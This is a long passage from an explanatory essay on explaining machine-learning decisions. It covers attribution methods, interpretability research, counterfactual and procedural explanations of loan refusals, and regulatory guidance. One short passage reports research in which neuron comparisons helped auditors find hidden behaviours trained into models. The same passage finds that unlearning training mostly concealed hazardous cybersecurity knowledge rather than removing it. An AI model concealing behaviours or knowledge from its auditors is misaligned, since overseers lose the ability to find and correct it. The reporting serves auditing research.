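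The largest contribution also doesn't identify the change that would reverse the decision. If the applicant had spent four years at the address, the average for refused applicants, the score would be 22 and the lender would still refuse the loan. A counterfactual explanation is meant to find a change that would lead to approval.

### LIME's local approximation

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, is another common method. It makes many slightly altered copies of a case, runs the model on each, and fits a simple model, usually a weighted sum, to the results. The copies most similar to the original count most in the fit. The weights of the simple model serve as the explanation. LIME needs only the model's inputs and outputs, so an engineer can use it on almost any model.

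Like any local explanation, LIME's depends on what counts as nearby. Under the altered loan rule, copies with incomes on both sides of €40,000 might give a penalty of five or six points per missed payment, which is wrong for everyone. The copies are also partly random, so two runs on the same case can give different explanations, and an engineer should at least check that a second run gives the same one. The credit company that Bhatt and colleagues interviewed found that LIME's results often clashed with human intuition, though that alone doesn't make them wrong, since the asthma rule did too.

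### How practitioners use these tools

Bhatt and colleagues interviewed about fifty people at roughly thirty organisations. Among the organisations that had deployed explanations, feature attribution was the most common method, and Shapley values were its most common form. The people who saw the explanations were mostly engineers, followed by specialists such as loan officers. No interviewee reported deploying a global explanation. Most of the organisations that had deployed explanations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice, so they may have been more interested in explanations than the average company.

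One organisation was building models to recognise drivers' facial expressions from video. Heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that matter most to a model's output, showed engineers that a model meant to detect raised cheeks was relying on the mouth, because people who raise their cheeks are often smiling. The heatmaps were useful for individual videos, but the organisation had about 100 million frames and found no way to combine the heatmaps into a general picture of where the model failed. An insurer tried a different method, which looks for the past cases that most influenced a prediction, but it kept returning the same unusual drivers, whichever customer the insurer asked about.

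Engineers, then, mostly compared an explanation with what they or a specialist expected and investigated if the two disagreed. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested how well data scientists do this. They gave eleven people at a large technology company a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Six had charts of a generalised additive model, and five had SHAP charts of a more complex model.

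The researchers had built six common problems into the exercise. For example, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age, as a careless analyst might do with missing values. The model then predicted unusually high incomes for 38-year-olds. The questions steered participants towards each problem, and any sign of confusion or suspicion counted as finding it. Even so, participants found only 2.5 of the six problems on average, and only four people questioned the jump at 38. One person who noticed the jump said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Participants rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average.

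Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These people had less confidence in the model, but they considered it just as ready for deployment as the others did. Across the survey, few participants mentioned suspicions about the data, the model or the tools. People using the additive model's charts read them more accurately than people using SHAP's.

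The participants were working with unfamiliar data and had no stake in the result, so engineers may do better with their own models. But later research has not been much more encouraging. Kaur and colleagues (2024) cite several studies in which practitioners and ordinary users misused these tools or trusted them too much.

Researchers have since applied Shapley-style explanations to language models that write code. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* asked 37 practitioners in 2025 to judge such explanations for six examples, including whether the explanations matched their own understanding. Surveys like this can show whether people find explanations helpful, but they are a poor test of faithfulness, because an explanation that revealed a hidden fault would probably not match what people expected.

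### Can attributions reveal an unknown fault?

A better test is to plant a fault in a model and see whether an explanation reveals it. Early demonstrations were promising. In 2016, for example, LIME's creators used it to show that an image model recognised wolves by the snow in the background. But people who already suspect that a model relies on snow know what to look for in the explanation.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues studied the harder case in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They imagined an engineer who receives a model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and does not know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the image. To create models that rely on such signals, they added a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to all the training images of one class. They confirmed that adding the same signal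 to other images usually made the models assign those images to that class.

Attribution methods highlighted the tag in images that contained it. On images without the tag, the explanations gave no clear sign that the model was flawed. To find the problem, an engineer would therefore need to suspect the tag already or happen to look at the right images. All the methods had trouble with the blurred background. They also raised false alarms by highlighting tags that the model did not use.

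Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate whether they would recommend models for recognising dog breeds, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Without a warning about possible faults, no type of explanation led them to clearly reject a faulty model. With a warning, people using attributions still gave a median rating of 3. The median fell to 2 only for people using a method that measures how much a model relies on a concept chosen in advance.

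*Explainer Divergence Scores* reached a more favourable conclusion later in 2022. It proposed a different way to score explanation methods and found that some may detect unknown faults. But a score can pick up small differences between explanations that a person would miss, so this does not show that an engineer looking at the explanations would notice the faults.

Recent evidence raises a more basic doubt about heatmaps. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained models to tell cats from dogs using three versions of the same photographs. In the first version, 80% of the dog photos and 20% of the cat photos had a faint watermark. In the second, half of each had it, so it was no help in telling the animals apart. The third had no watermarks.

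The models trained on the first version learned to use the watermark. Their AUC was 0.92 on similar images but fell to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. The watermark stood out in the heatmaps for all the models, including those that had never seen one in training. If heatmaps showed what a model has learned, it would have stood out much more for the models that had learned to use it. Whether a test image had a watermark explained over 45% of the variation in the importance that five popular methods gave to that area, while whether the watermark had been informative during training explained at most 3%. The heatmaps looked similar to the output of a simple edge-detection filter, which doesn't use a model.

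In a well-known case from 2019, a heatmap highlighted a photographer's watermark in pictures of horses, and researchers took this as evidence that the model relied on it. The model may well have done so, but Clark and colleagues' results suggest that the heatmap would have highlighted the watermark even if it hadn't. Engineers can check by removing the watermark and seeing whether the prediction changes. The experiment tested a particular set of methods on images, so it doesn't directly count against attributions for a table of features like the loan applicant's, which has nothing like a sharp edge.

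Attributions can work better when researchers choose the comparisons carefully. In *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026), attributions helped show which genes biological models relied on and where the models might be taking shortcuts. The conclusions depended on suitable baselines and controls, and the researchers had to use synthetic data to check attributions against a known answer. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of these methods, notes that few evaluations involve experts doing the tasks the model is deployed for.

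Several explanation methods, including attribution, can produce plausible explanations for a neural network with random parameters, which has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to respond to the pictures, because it ran many comparisons without correcting for chance. The paper recommends testing each explanation against explicit alternatives and reporting how uncertain it is.

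### Looking inside the network

Attribution links a model's inputs to its output. *Mechanistic interpretability* tries to explain what happens in between by finding the internal parts of a network that represent a concept, then changing them to test the explanation. If a part represents Colorado, switching it off should make the model worse at text about Colorado and leave its performance on other text mostly unchanged. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that an explanation is useful for debugging only if it identifies a stable part of the model, predicts what changing that part will do, and makes clear what would count as failure.

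The obvious parts to study are neurons, the small units in a network that each compute one number from the numbers they receive. A neuron is active, or fires, when its number is far from zero. For years, many researchers thought neurons were the wrong parts to study. Anthropic (2023) gave the example of a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons. Researchers therefore trained a second network, often a sparse autoencoder, to separate the mixed activity into cleaner features. But they were then studying an approximation of the model, which may leave out or distort something important.

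In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this detour is mostly unnecessary. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job when a neuron's positive and negative activity are counted separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and researchers do not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. In 2023 an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in the model it studied.

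Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and better-designed models. On this account, many neurons that seem to mix unrelated things began with one idea and expanded to neighbouring ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later the phrase "do it yourself", which contains neither sequence. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the 90% figure comes from preliminary checks that depend on someone's judgement of what counts as one job.

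In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper from Goodfire, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) intervened on the neurons of a related model. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activity in the parts they studied increased the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Given a description, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, but this was a fairly easy test because the alternatives were random texts. In a harder test, they switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activity with activity simulated from the description. This repaired 73% as much of the damage as the best possible replacement would have.

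Later in November, research from Anthropic's fellowship programme supported part of this view. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in a Llama model fires for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. In both cases, it pushes the model towards the word "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Facts were still spread over many neurons, but these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

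Even if most neurons have a clear meaning, engineers still have to deal with how many there are. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a pseudonymous reply to Goodfire, measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each word or piece of a word to keep the rise in prediction error within 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. The reply does not test Cammarata's claim that most neurons have one job, but it shows why a model could be very hard to follow even if that claim is true. A loan formula with 286,000 terms would be decomposable in Lipton's sense, because each term would mean something, but nobody could work through it.

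An engineer does not always need to understand the whole model. Finding the few neurons behind one fault may be enough. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared models before and after extra training that gave them hidden behaviours. Looking at which neurons had changed helped an auditor find those behaviours. Neurons also detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually less well than classifiers trained for the task.

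Shone and Dunlap also examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. These models did worse on a test of that knowledge, but evidence from their neurons suggested that most of the training methods had hidden the knowledge instead of removing it.

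## What do the affected person and the wider public need?

An engineer can use an explanation to change the model, but an applicant who was refused a loan cannot, and neither can most of the public. The applicant and the public also want to know different things.

The applicant is asking about one case. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) lists three things an explanation might help them do: understand why the decision was reached, contest it, and find out what would have to change to get a better result in future.

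The wider public wants to know whether anyone should use the system at all. That depends on facts such as how often the lender rejects people who would have repaid, and whether those mistakes fall mostly on one group. The public can't learn these facts from a single case, and a lender may give one applicant a good explanation while treating thousands of others badly.

P7001, a transparency standard from the engineering association IEEE, has separate scales for end users and for the wider public and bystanders. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025) summarises the end users' scale, which runs from no transparency at level 0, through answers to "why?" at level 3 and "what if?" at level 4, to explanations that continuously adapt to the user at level 5. A refused borrower doesn't quite fit either group, because the person who uses a lender's software is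 usually the loan officer.

The same person can belong to both audiences. Winikoff and colleagues cite interviews in which people often took the viewpoint of a role other than their own. Someone who asks a bank about a refused loan application may later sign a petition against credit scoring, and will need different information for each.

### Why an engineer's explanation is little help

Suppose the lender sends the applicant the Shapley values its engineers see: −10 for income, −12 for missed payments and −8 for the address. These numbers are faithful to the model, but the applicant would need to know that they describe the difference from an average applicant, and even then could not tell how much more income would have led to approval. An engineer can run the model again or look at other cases to see whether −12 is unusual, but the applicant has only their own case.

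*Explainable AI, but explainable to whom?* (Gerlings, Jensen and Shollo, 2021) describes a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity, in which more accurate explanations are harder for people without a background in AI to follow. This is plausible for complex models. The loan formula is an exception because its full explanation is one line of arithmetic.

Developers are also badly placed to judge whether an explanation will make sense to other people. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) uses the phrase "the inmates running the asylum" for letting the experts who best understand a model decide what counts as a good explanation of it. Research can also leave out the people who need the explanations. Gerlings and colleagues studied how different people's needs for explanation arose while a Nordic start-up developed software to assess Covid-19 patients from lung X-rays. They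 interviewed seven of the company's employees but no radiologists or patients, because no hospital had yet tried the product.

### Contrasts and selected causes

Miller surveyed over 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to one another. One of the main findings is that explanations are contrastive. People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else they expected. Miller calls the expected alternative the foil.

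The refused applicant might have either of two foils in mind:

- A colleague has the same income and has also lived at the same address for one year, but has never missed a payment. The colleague scores 32 and gets the loan. The difference is the missed payments.
- A sister has the same income and has also missed two payments, but has lived at her address for six years. She scores 26 and gets the loan. The difference is the address.

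Both answers are true, but each would puzzle someone who had asked the other question. A contrast also makes the explainer's job easier, since in this example they don't need to mention income. *Explainable AI* (2017), which draws on the same research, notes that answering a question that compares two cases requires knowing only the difference between them, not every cause.

People also rarely want the complete cause of an event. They are used to selecting one or two causes from many, though Miller warns that cognitive biases influence the selection. Statistics alone tend to disappoint them, so hearing that people with two missed payments default more often is less satisfying than hearing why they do. Finally, explanations are social, so a good one depends on what the listener already knows. An applicant who already knows about the missed payments may learn more from hearing that the lender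 counts years at an address.

Most of this research is about how people explain things to each other. It gives good grounds to expect that borrowers will prefer short, contrastive reasons, but it does not settle which reasons a lender should choose.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation states what values some features would have needed for the result to be different, with everything else unchanged. Ideally, these values are as close as possible to the actual ones. In an example from Wachter and colleagues, a loan applicant with an annual income of £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have been enough.

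*Semantics and explanation* (2020) points out that this is the contrastive form Miller describes, with approval as the foil. It also suits lenders, because they don't have to publish the model or make applicants understand it. Software can find a counterfactual by altering an application and running the model until the result changes. The table shows some of the changes the lender could report to the refused applicant, who scored 16 and needed 25.

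| Change | New score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Income of €39,000 | 25 | Approved |
| No missed payments | 32 | Approved |
| One missed payment | 24 | Refused |
| Six years at current address | 26 | Approved |
| One missed payment and income of €31,000 | 25 | Approved |

These statements are more useful than a bare list of reasons. An applicant whose letter mentioned only "missed payments" would not know that one fewer would still have left them a point short.

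Counterfactuals may also give the applicant recourse, meaning the ability to get a better decision in future by changing their circumstances. They are less obviously suited to showing that the lender made a mistake.

### Which change should the lender report?

Four of the five changes would have led to approval, and the lender has to choose which of them to put in the letter. Software usually looks for the nearest one, which requires a way to compare euros with missed payments and years. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, report that researchers have mostly settled on a measure from Wachter and colleagues:

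> d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

Here *x* is the real applicant and *x′* is the altered one. For each feature *k*, the software divides the size of the change by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), then adds up the results. Half the people in the training data fall within one MAD of the median.

Suppose half the lender's past borrowers earned within €6,000 of the median income, so the median absolute deviation (MAD) for income is €6,000. Suppose also that the MAD is one for missed payments and two for years at an address. Dividing each change by its MAD gives a distance of 1.5 for raising the applicant's income by €9,000, 2 for removing both missed payments, and 2.5 for adding five years at the address. If the letter may name only one feature, it will name income, because that change has the smallest distance.

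A second lender uses the same formula, but its borrowers have similar salaries, and half of them earn within €3,000 of the median. The same €9,000 is now a distance of 3, so this lender will name the missed payments in its letter, even though the applicant and the scoring rule are the same. Barocas and colleagues object that such distances reflect the spread of the training data, while the applicant cares about the money, time and effort each change would take.

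They also point out that features do not correspond neatly to things people can do. Suppose the applicant gets the letter about income and takes a job in another city that pays €39,000. They now have no years at their current address, so their score is 23 and the lender refuses them again. The letter was true because it assumed that everything else stayed the same, but taking the better-paid job also meant changing address. The applicant might not have known that the lender counted that.

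Sometimes the easiest route to approval is missing from the letter. If the lender ignores missed payments after three years, and one of the applicant's is two years old, the applicant could wait a year. With the same income, one missed payment and two years at the address, they would then score 26. In the table, one missed payment leads to a failure only because the time at the address stays the same.

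Barocas and colleagues raise several other difficulties:

- A change that helps with a loan may be bad for the rest of someone's life. A borrower might stay in a job with poor health insurance because a letter recommended longer employment.
- Lenders regularly retrain their models, so a change that would work today may not work next year. Wachter and colleagues have suggested treating a counterfactual as a promise that the lender must keep.
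- A model may favour people with two to four years in a job over those with five or more. Someone who overshoots the target could end up worse off.
- Loans come with interest rates. A borrower who learns how to qualify for an expensive loan learns little about how to get a cheap one.

The lender can exploit these choices, for example by describing whichever route to the loan earns it the most. Even a well-meaning lender could mislead people by always looking for the easiest change. If the model relied heavily on race, a counterfactual about income might convince applicants that they were refused because of something they could control.

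American credit notices traditionally take a different approach and list up to about four "principal reasons" for a refusal. One officially suggested method is to pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for all applicants. For the invented applicant, missed payments would come first. Such notices are more useful for learning what counted against an applicant than for working out what to do about it. They can also be very vague. For example, a lender may write "length of residence" without adding that it was too short.

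To choose the most helpful counterfactual, a lender would have to know about the applicant's health, family and plans. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, because the lender would have to intrude on people's privacy to respect their choices. The alternative is to offer several counterfactuals, or a tool for trying out changes, and let applicants decide what suits their own lives. But lenders that keep their models secret have a reason to limit these answers, because they could reveal the model.

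Barocas and colleagues propose that lenders should at least disclose how they generate their explanations. They also suggest exploring a legal duty to act in the applicant's interests, like a lawyer's duty to a client, and studying what people do after they receive an explanation. Disclosing the method seems easiest to start with, though an applicant who reads that the lender uses median absolute deviations will probably need help from an adviser. Many of the difficulties are smaller if the lender uses a simple formula and publishes it, since applicants can then work out the effect of their own plans by hand.

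### Rules that people can follow but not accept

None of these explanations would satisfy the person in Hesse who knew their address counted towards the score and asked what their flat had to do with their finances.

Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, distinguish inscrutable models from nonintuitive ones. A model is *inscrutable* if people cannot understand it even when they can inspect it. It is *nonintuitive* if people can understand its rules but the statistical relationships behind them make no intuitive sense. A clearer description of the rules helps only with inscrutability, because addressing nonintuitiveness requires an explanation of why the rules are what they are.

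The invented loan model is not inscrutable, but part of it may be nonintuitive. Most people can see why missed payments matter to a lender. It is much less obvious why living at an address for 20 years should earn 38 points more than living there for one year.

Selbst and Barocas argue that people who want explanations in order to check whether a system is acceptable usually rely on intuition. They read the rule and see whether it looks reasonable. This catches some obviously bad rules, as it did when doctors recognised what was wrong with the asthma rule. But organisations value machine learning partly because it finds patterns nobody would have thought of, and people can't clearly tell by intuition whether a strange rule is a discovery or a mistake. To find out, someone has to look beyond the model, at how its developers built it and what alternatives they considered.

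Even a good statistical reason may not be enough for the public. Austria's employment service planned to use software, known as the AMS algorithm, to sort job-seekers by their chances of finding work. *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2023) describes the plan. People with medium chances would have received the usual support, such as training. Those with high chances would have received less, and those with low chances would have gone to a different facility. An employee would have confirmed or corrected each result.

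The software used age, gender, citizenship and education, among other features, and counted caring responsibilities only for women. Its reference group was young men with a secondary education. After a short pilot in 2018 and a public controversy, legal objections stopped the project.

A woman could have received a clear and faithful explanation that her sex had lowered her score. The prediction might have been accurate, if employers were less likely to hire women. Whether a public service should use that prediction to decide what help she gets is a question for everyone who pays for the service or may one day need it. The answer also depends on what happens to people with low scores. In theory, a lower score could bring someone more support, but critics argued that in practice the system could make their treatment worse.

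Schmude and colleagues explained this system to 30 people, including some who might use it or be subject to it. All of them saw a flowchart of the whole process, including the employee's part in it, and received further information as text, in a conversation or through an interactive display. Afterwards, participants could discuss whether the system was fair, though the detail and quality of their reasoning varied with how well they understood it. The study is too small to show which format works best, but it suggests that ordinary people can debate the use of a system without an engineer's knowledge of the model if someone explains the whole process to them.

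### Do explanations make decisions seem fairer?

A lender might hope that a good explanation will at least make a refusal feel fair. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, tested this with invented decisions about loans, promotions, car insurance and other matters, all of which went against the person concerned. They compared four kinds of explanation:

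- *Input influence* lists how strongly each feature counted for or against the person.
- *Sensitivity* gives how much each feature would have had to differ to change the result, much like a set of counterfactuals.
- *Case-based* explanations describe a similar person from the past.
- *Demographic* explanations give statistics for people of the same age, sex, income or occupation.

In one online experiment, 325 people each saw 12 cases, all with the same kind of explanation or all with none. The kind of explanation generally made no significant difference to how fair they thought the decisions were. It did make some difference to whether they thought the loan process was fair and whether they thought the system had considered appropriate factors.

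In another study, 65 people read about individuals turned down by four lenders or insurers, each of which gave a different kind of explanation. This time the differences were clear. Case-based explanations, which cite a similar person's outcome, did worst, particularly against sensitivity explanations, which say what would have changed the decision. Some remarks from interviews with 19 other people fit this result. One participant approved of a lender that rejected a man but told him what would have led to approval, saying "reject him, but give him alternatives". The same participant objected to judging someone by a similar person's failure, because other circumstances might have caused it.

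Most borrowers get one letter at a time, so the first experiment is probably closer to ordinary life, though someone who applies to several banks may compare their answers. Participants in that experiment may have responded as they did because they were judging the features themselves. If someone thinks a lender should not consider a person's sex, presenting the effect of sex in a different format is unlikely to change their mind. Some participants rejected the idea of judging a person by statistics about others, and no format can address that objection.

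The people and decisions were fictional, and the explanations did not come from real models, so the experiments measured only how fair the decisions seemed. A lender that used this measure to choose its letters could make refusals more acceptable without improving the decisions.

### How much information reaches each group

Recent evidence suggests that these audiences, despite their differences, want some of the same kinds of transparency. Between October 2025 and April 2026, Smith, Chopra and colleagues surveyed 400 people in 27 countries about generative AI tools such as chatbots (*Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, 2026). The participants were end-users, builders (who develop AI or put it into products) and policymakers (who work on or advise on its regulation).

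Participants rated the importance of 13 kinds of information, including sources, plain-language explanations, privacy policies and independent audits. They also reported whether an AI tool they used provided each one. Smith and colleagues calculated the gap between importance and availability by converting the importance ratings to a scale from 0 to 100 and subtracting the percentage of people who said the information was available.

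| | End-users | Builders | Policymakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 250 | 94 | 56 |
| Say current practice reflects their needs very well | 28% | 53% | 49% |
| Average importance (0–100) | 82 | 84 | 83 |
| Average reported availability | 47% | 65% | 60% |
| Average gap (points) | 35 | 17 | 22 |
| Know of or have used system cards | 29% | 73% | 68% |

These gaps come from the paper's main text, but the note to one of its charts gives them as 36, 19 and 23. On either set of figures, the groups considered the information about equally important and differed mainly in how much of it they thought they had. All three put accuracy and privacy first when asked what mattered most to them in using AI.

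System cards are documents in which developers describe how they built and tested a system, along with its limits and known risks. They are usually public, but most end-users had never heard of them. Those who had rated their usefulness at 69 out of 100, compared with 80 among builders. Builders were also more likely than end-users to say that privacy information was available (80% against 66%), perhaps because builders know where to look. All three groups lacked indications of how confident a system is in its answer, with a gap of 55 points for end-users and about 30 for the other two groups.

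End-users cared more about sources, while policymakers cared more about training data, audits and effects on society. Builders were more interested than end-users in understanding how AI works. Preferences also changed with the task. When the question was about the location of the magnetic north pole, 12% of end-users put a statement of what the system should not be used for among their three most useful items, compared with 44% when the question was about a long headache. Builders became more interested in matters such as audits and training data when they had to choose a model for a product.

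This complicates the claim that each audience needs a different explanation. Part of the problem may be that developers publish information in places and forms that suit people like themselves. But people who want the same kind of information can still need it in different words. An end-user and an engineer may both rate a plain-language explanation as very important but disagree about what counts as plain. Smith and colleagues themselves warn against treating the shared goals as an argument for a single standard.

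The size of the gaps is hard to interpret because the calculation subtracts a percentage of people from a rating. It also leaves out everyone who did not know whether something was available, including 121 of the 400 people for independent audits. If the information failed to reach those people, the shortfall is larger. The comparison between groups is more informative, although most of the policymakers were recruited through the researchers' personal contacts and may not be typical.

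The survey also did not cover loans, jobs or benefits. A chatbot user chooses the tool, can ask it another question and can often check the answer elsewhere, whereas a refused borrower chose neither the lender's model nor the information it used. Still, end-users in a follow-up discussion wanted to know about more than the tools' answers, and one asked of the companies behind them, "Who is going to hold them responsible?"

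## What can an explanation of the procedure do that an explanation of the model cannot?

Someone who asks who is responsible for a decision will not find the answer in a model's weights. A *technical explanation* is an account of how a model turned inputs into an output, such as the table of the loan applicant's points. A *procedural explanation* is an account of how an organisation made the decision. It should cover:

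- what the system is for
- who authorised its use
- which data the organisation used and where they came from
- how it tested the system
- what the human reviewer did and had the power to do
- how to appeal.

All of these are facts about the organisation, so a lender can give a full procedural explanation of a model that nobody understands. To the refused loan applicant, it might write:

> We use a scoring model to estimate whether applicants will repay a personal loan. Our credit committee approved the model in January and reviews it every year. The model used the income on your payslips, a payment record from a credit bureau and the address history on your form. When we tested it on 5,000 past borrowers, it would have refused 12% of those who repaid. A loan officer compared your data with your documents before refusing the loan. Officers can correct data, and can approve someone with a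 low score if they record a reason. You can challenge the decision by contacting our review team within 30 days. A different officer will consider your case and any new documents, and reply within 14 days.

The letter and the score formula answer different questions.

| What the applicant can find out | From the letter | From the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Where the record of missed payments came from | Yes | No |
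| Whether an officer could have approved the loan anyway | Yes | No |
| How often the model would have refused past borrowers who repaid | Yes | No |
| Who will reconsider the case, and by when | Yes | No |
| How far the score fell short | No | Yes |
| How much each year at an address counts | No | Yes |
| Whether one fewer missed payment would have been enough | No | Yes |

Suppose the credit bureau recorded one of the two missed payments by mistake. The applicant learns from the letter where to look for the error and whom to tell. But correcting it only raises the score to 24, one point short, so an applicant who has seen only the letter may appeal on that ground alone and lose. An applicant who also had the formula would know to look for another €1,000 of income, perhaps a bonus missing from the payslips.

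### The ICO and Turing guidance

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science, divide explanations in a similar way. Their joint guidance is called *Explaining decisions made with AI*. One chapter, *What goes into an explanation?*, separates process-based explanations, which show that an organisation governed its system well, from outcome-based explanations, which clarify one particular decision. It also lists six types of explanation, each with a process-based and an outcome-based part. For the invented lender, they might look like this:

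| Type | Process-based | Outcome-based |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale | How the lender made sure it could explain the model's results | Why this applicant scored 16, in plain words |
| Responsibility | Who built, approved and runs the model | Whom to ask for a human review, and what happens next |
| Data | Where the training data came from and how the lender checked them | Which records about this applicant the lender used |
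| Fairness | How the lender tested for bias | Whether similar applicants got the same result |
| Safety and performance | How the lender measures and monitors accuracy | Whether the system worked reliably in this case |
| Impact | Which effects on people the lender considered beforehand | What the refusal means for this applicant |

The ICO distinguishes process-based explanations, which cover the system in general, from outcome-based explanations, which cover a particular case. This differs from the distinction between procedural and technical explanations, because an outcome-based explanation includes both kinds of information. It describes the model's technical rationale, meaning how its variables and rules produced the result, in everyday language. It also gives the source of the applicant's data, the reasoning of any human who took part, and the way to get a review, which are all procedural.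 A lender that gave only process-based information could therefore describe its governance in detail without telling the applicant anything about their own case.

The guidance is advice on good practice. It is not a statutory code, as the ICO and the Turing Institute state in *Part 2*. The ICO put it under review after the Data (Use and Access) Act became law in June 2025. On 31 March 2026 the ICO published separate draft guidance on automated decisions, according to the law firm Stevens & Bolton (2026) in *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. It took comments until 29 May, according to another law firm, Freeths (2026), in *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance*. The draft advises organisations against "overly-technical or complex explanations of algorithms", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*.

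A statutory code on AI and automated decisions is also due. Regulations in force since 12 May 2026 require the ICO to prepare it, and Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms* (2026) expected it later in the year. The six types are still a useful checklist, but following them may not be enough for a British lender.

### Proving that everyone faced the same rule

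The applicant has to take the lender's letter on trust. The lender might have applied its model to most people and quietly made exceptions for friends of the manager. Publishing the formula would not settle this, because applicants still would not know whether the lender had used it in their own case.

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) proposed that an organisation should be able to prove procedural regularity, meaning that it made its decisions under an announced set of rules and applied them consistently. It must also have fixed the rules before it knew whom they would affect, so that it could not design them against a particular person. It can prove all this while keeping the rules secret.

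The method uses two tools from cryptography. A *commitment* works like a sealed envelope. It is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Nobody can work out the file from the string, and the owner cannot later pass off a different file as the original. A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The lender would use them in this order:

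1. Before accepting applications, it publishes a commitment *A* to its formula and threshold.
2. For each applicant, it makes a commitment *B* to the data it used and a commitment *C* to the decision.
3. It publishes a zero-knowledge proof that applying the rule in *A* to the data in *B* gives the decision in *C*.

Applicants can check the proof with software and confirm with one another that they all have the same *A*. They never learn that a missed payment lowers a score by eight points. The lender could also give each applicant the key to their own *B*, so they can check whether their data are right. If someone sues, a court can order the lender to open *A* and confirm that the formula inside is the one it used.

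Decisions that involve chance need an extra safeguard. Every year the US government holds a lottery for 50,000 immigration visas. Publishing the lottery's code would not show that officials had run it only once, since they could have kept running it until the names they wanted came up. Kroll and colleagues suggest deriving all the random choices from one starting number that no interested party controls. An auditor can then rerun the draw and get the same winners.

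Procedural regularity would not protect the applicant from a bad rule. If a programmer had typed 18 instead of 8, every proof would still succeed, because the lender would have deducted 18 points from everyone. Another technique, software verification, could catch the typing error by comparing the program with a written specification, but could not show that the specification was sensible. Kroll and colleagues accept this and describe justifying a rule as a separate challenge.

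They also suggest extending the proofs to some questions of fairness, such as whether a credit score would have been the same if the applicant's sex were different. In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017), the legal scholar Pauline Kim replied that technical tools alone cannot prevent discrimination, because the causes of bias often lie in wider social processes and not in the code. For example, the loan formula does not use sex, so it would pass a test that changed only the applicant's sex. It would still refuse more women than men in a town where women earn less.

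The main practical obstacle is computing time. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that researchers have produced such proofs for small models, but that the largest models would need orders of magnitude more computing time than is commercially viable. None of the four vendors it examined offers such proofs. A lender using a three-term formula, or even a modest neural network, should still be able to produce them. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) works through a case in which a financial institution proves to an auditor that its credit scores came from the approved model, without revealing the model's parameters.

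Companies mostly use secure hardware instead, according to *ZK-SR117* (2026), a proposal for proving that lending is fair. A bank runs its checks inside a protected part of a processor, and the processor certifies which program ran there. An examiner then has to trust the hardware's manufacturer but not the bank.

### Publishing what the system is for

If consistency is not enough, people also need a way to judge the rule. Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020), in *Transparency as design publicity*, object that counterfactual explanations take the rule for granted. A borrower who learns that an income of €39,000 would have been enough has learned nothing about why the lender judges people by income, or whether it should. Their alternative, *design publicity*, requires an organisation to publish four things:

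- *Value transparency*: the system's goals, including constraints such as fairness, and the reasons for them.
- *Translation transparency*: how the designers turned those goals into something a computer can measure.
- *Performance transparency*: how well the system meets the goals, and how the designers tested it.
- *Consistency transparency*: proof that the organisation applies the same rule to everyone, and notice of any change to it.

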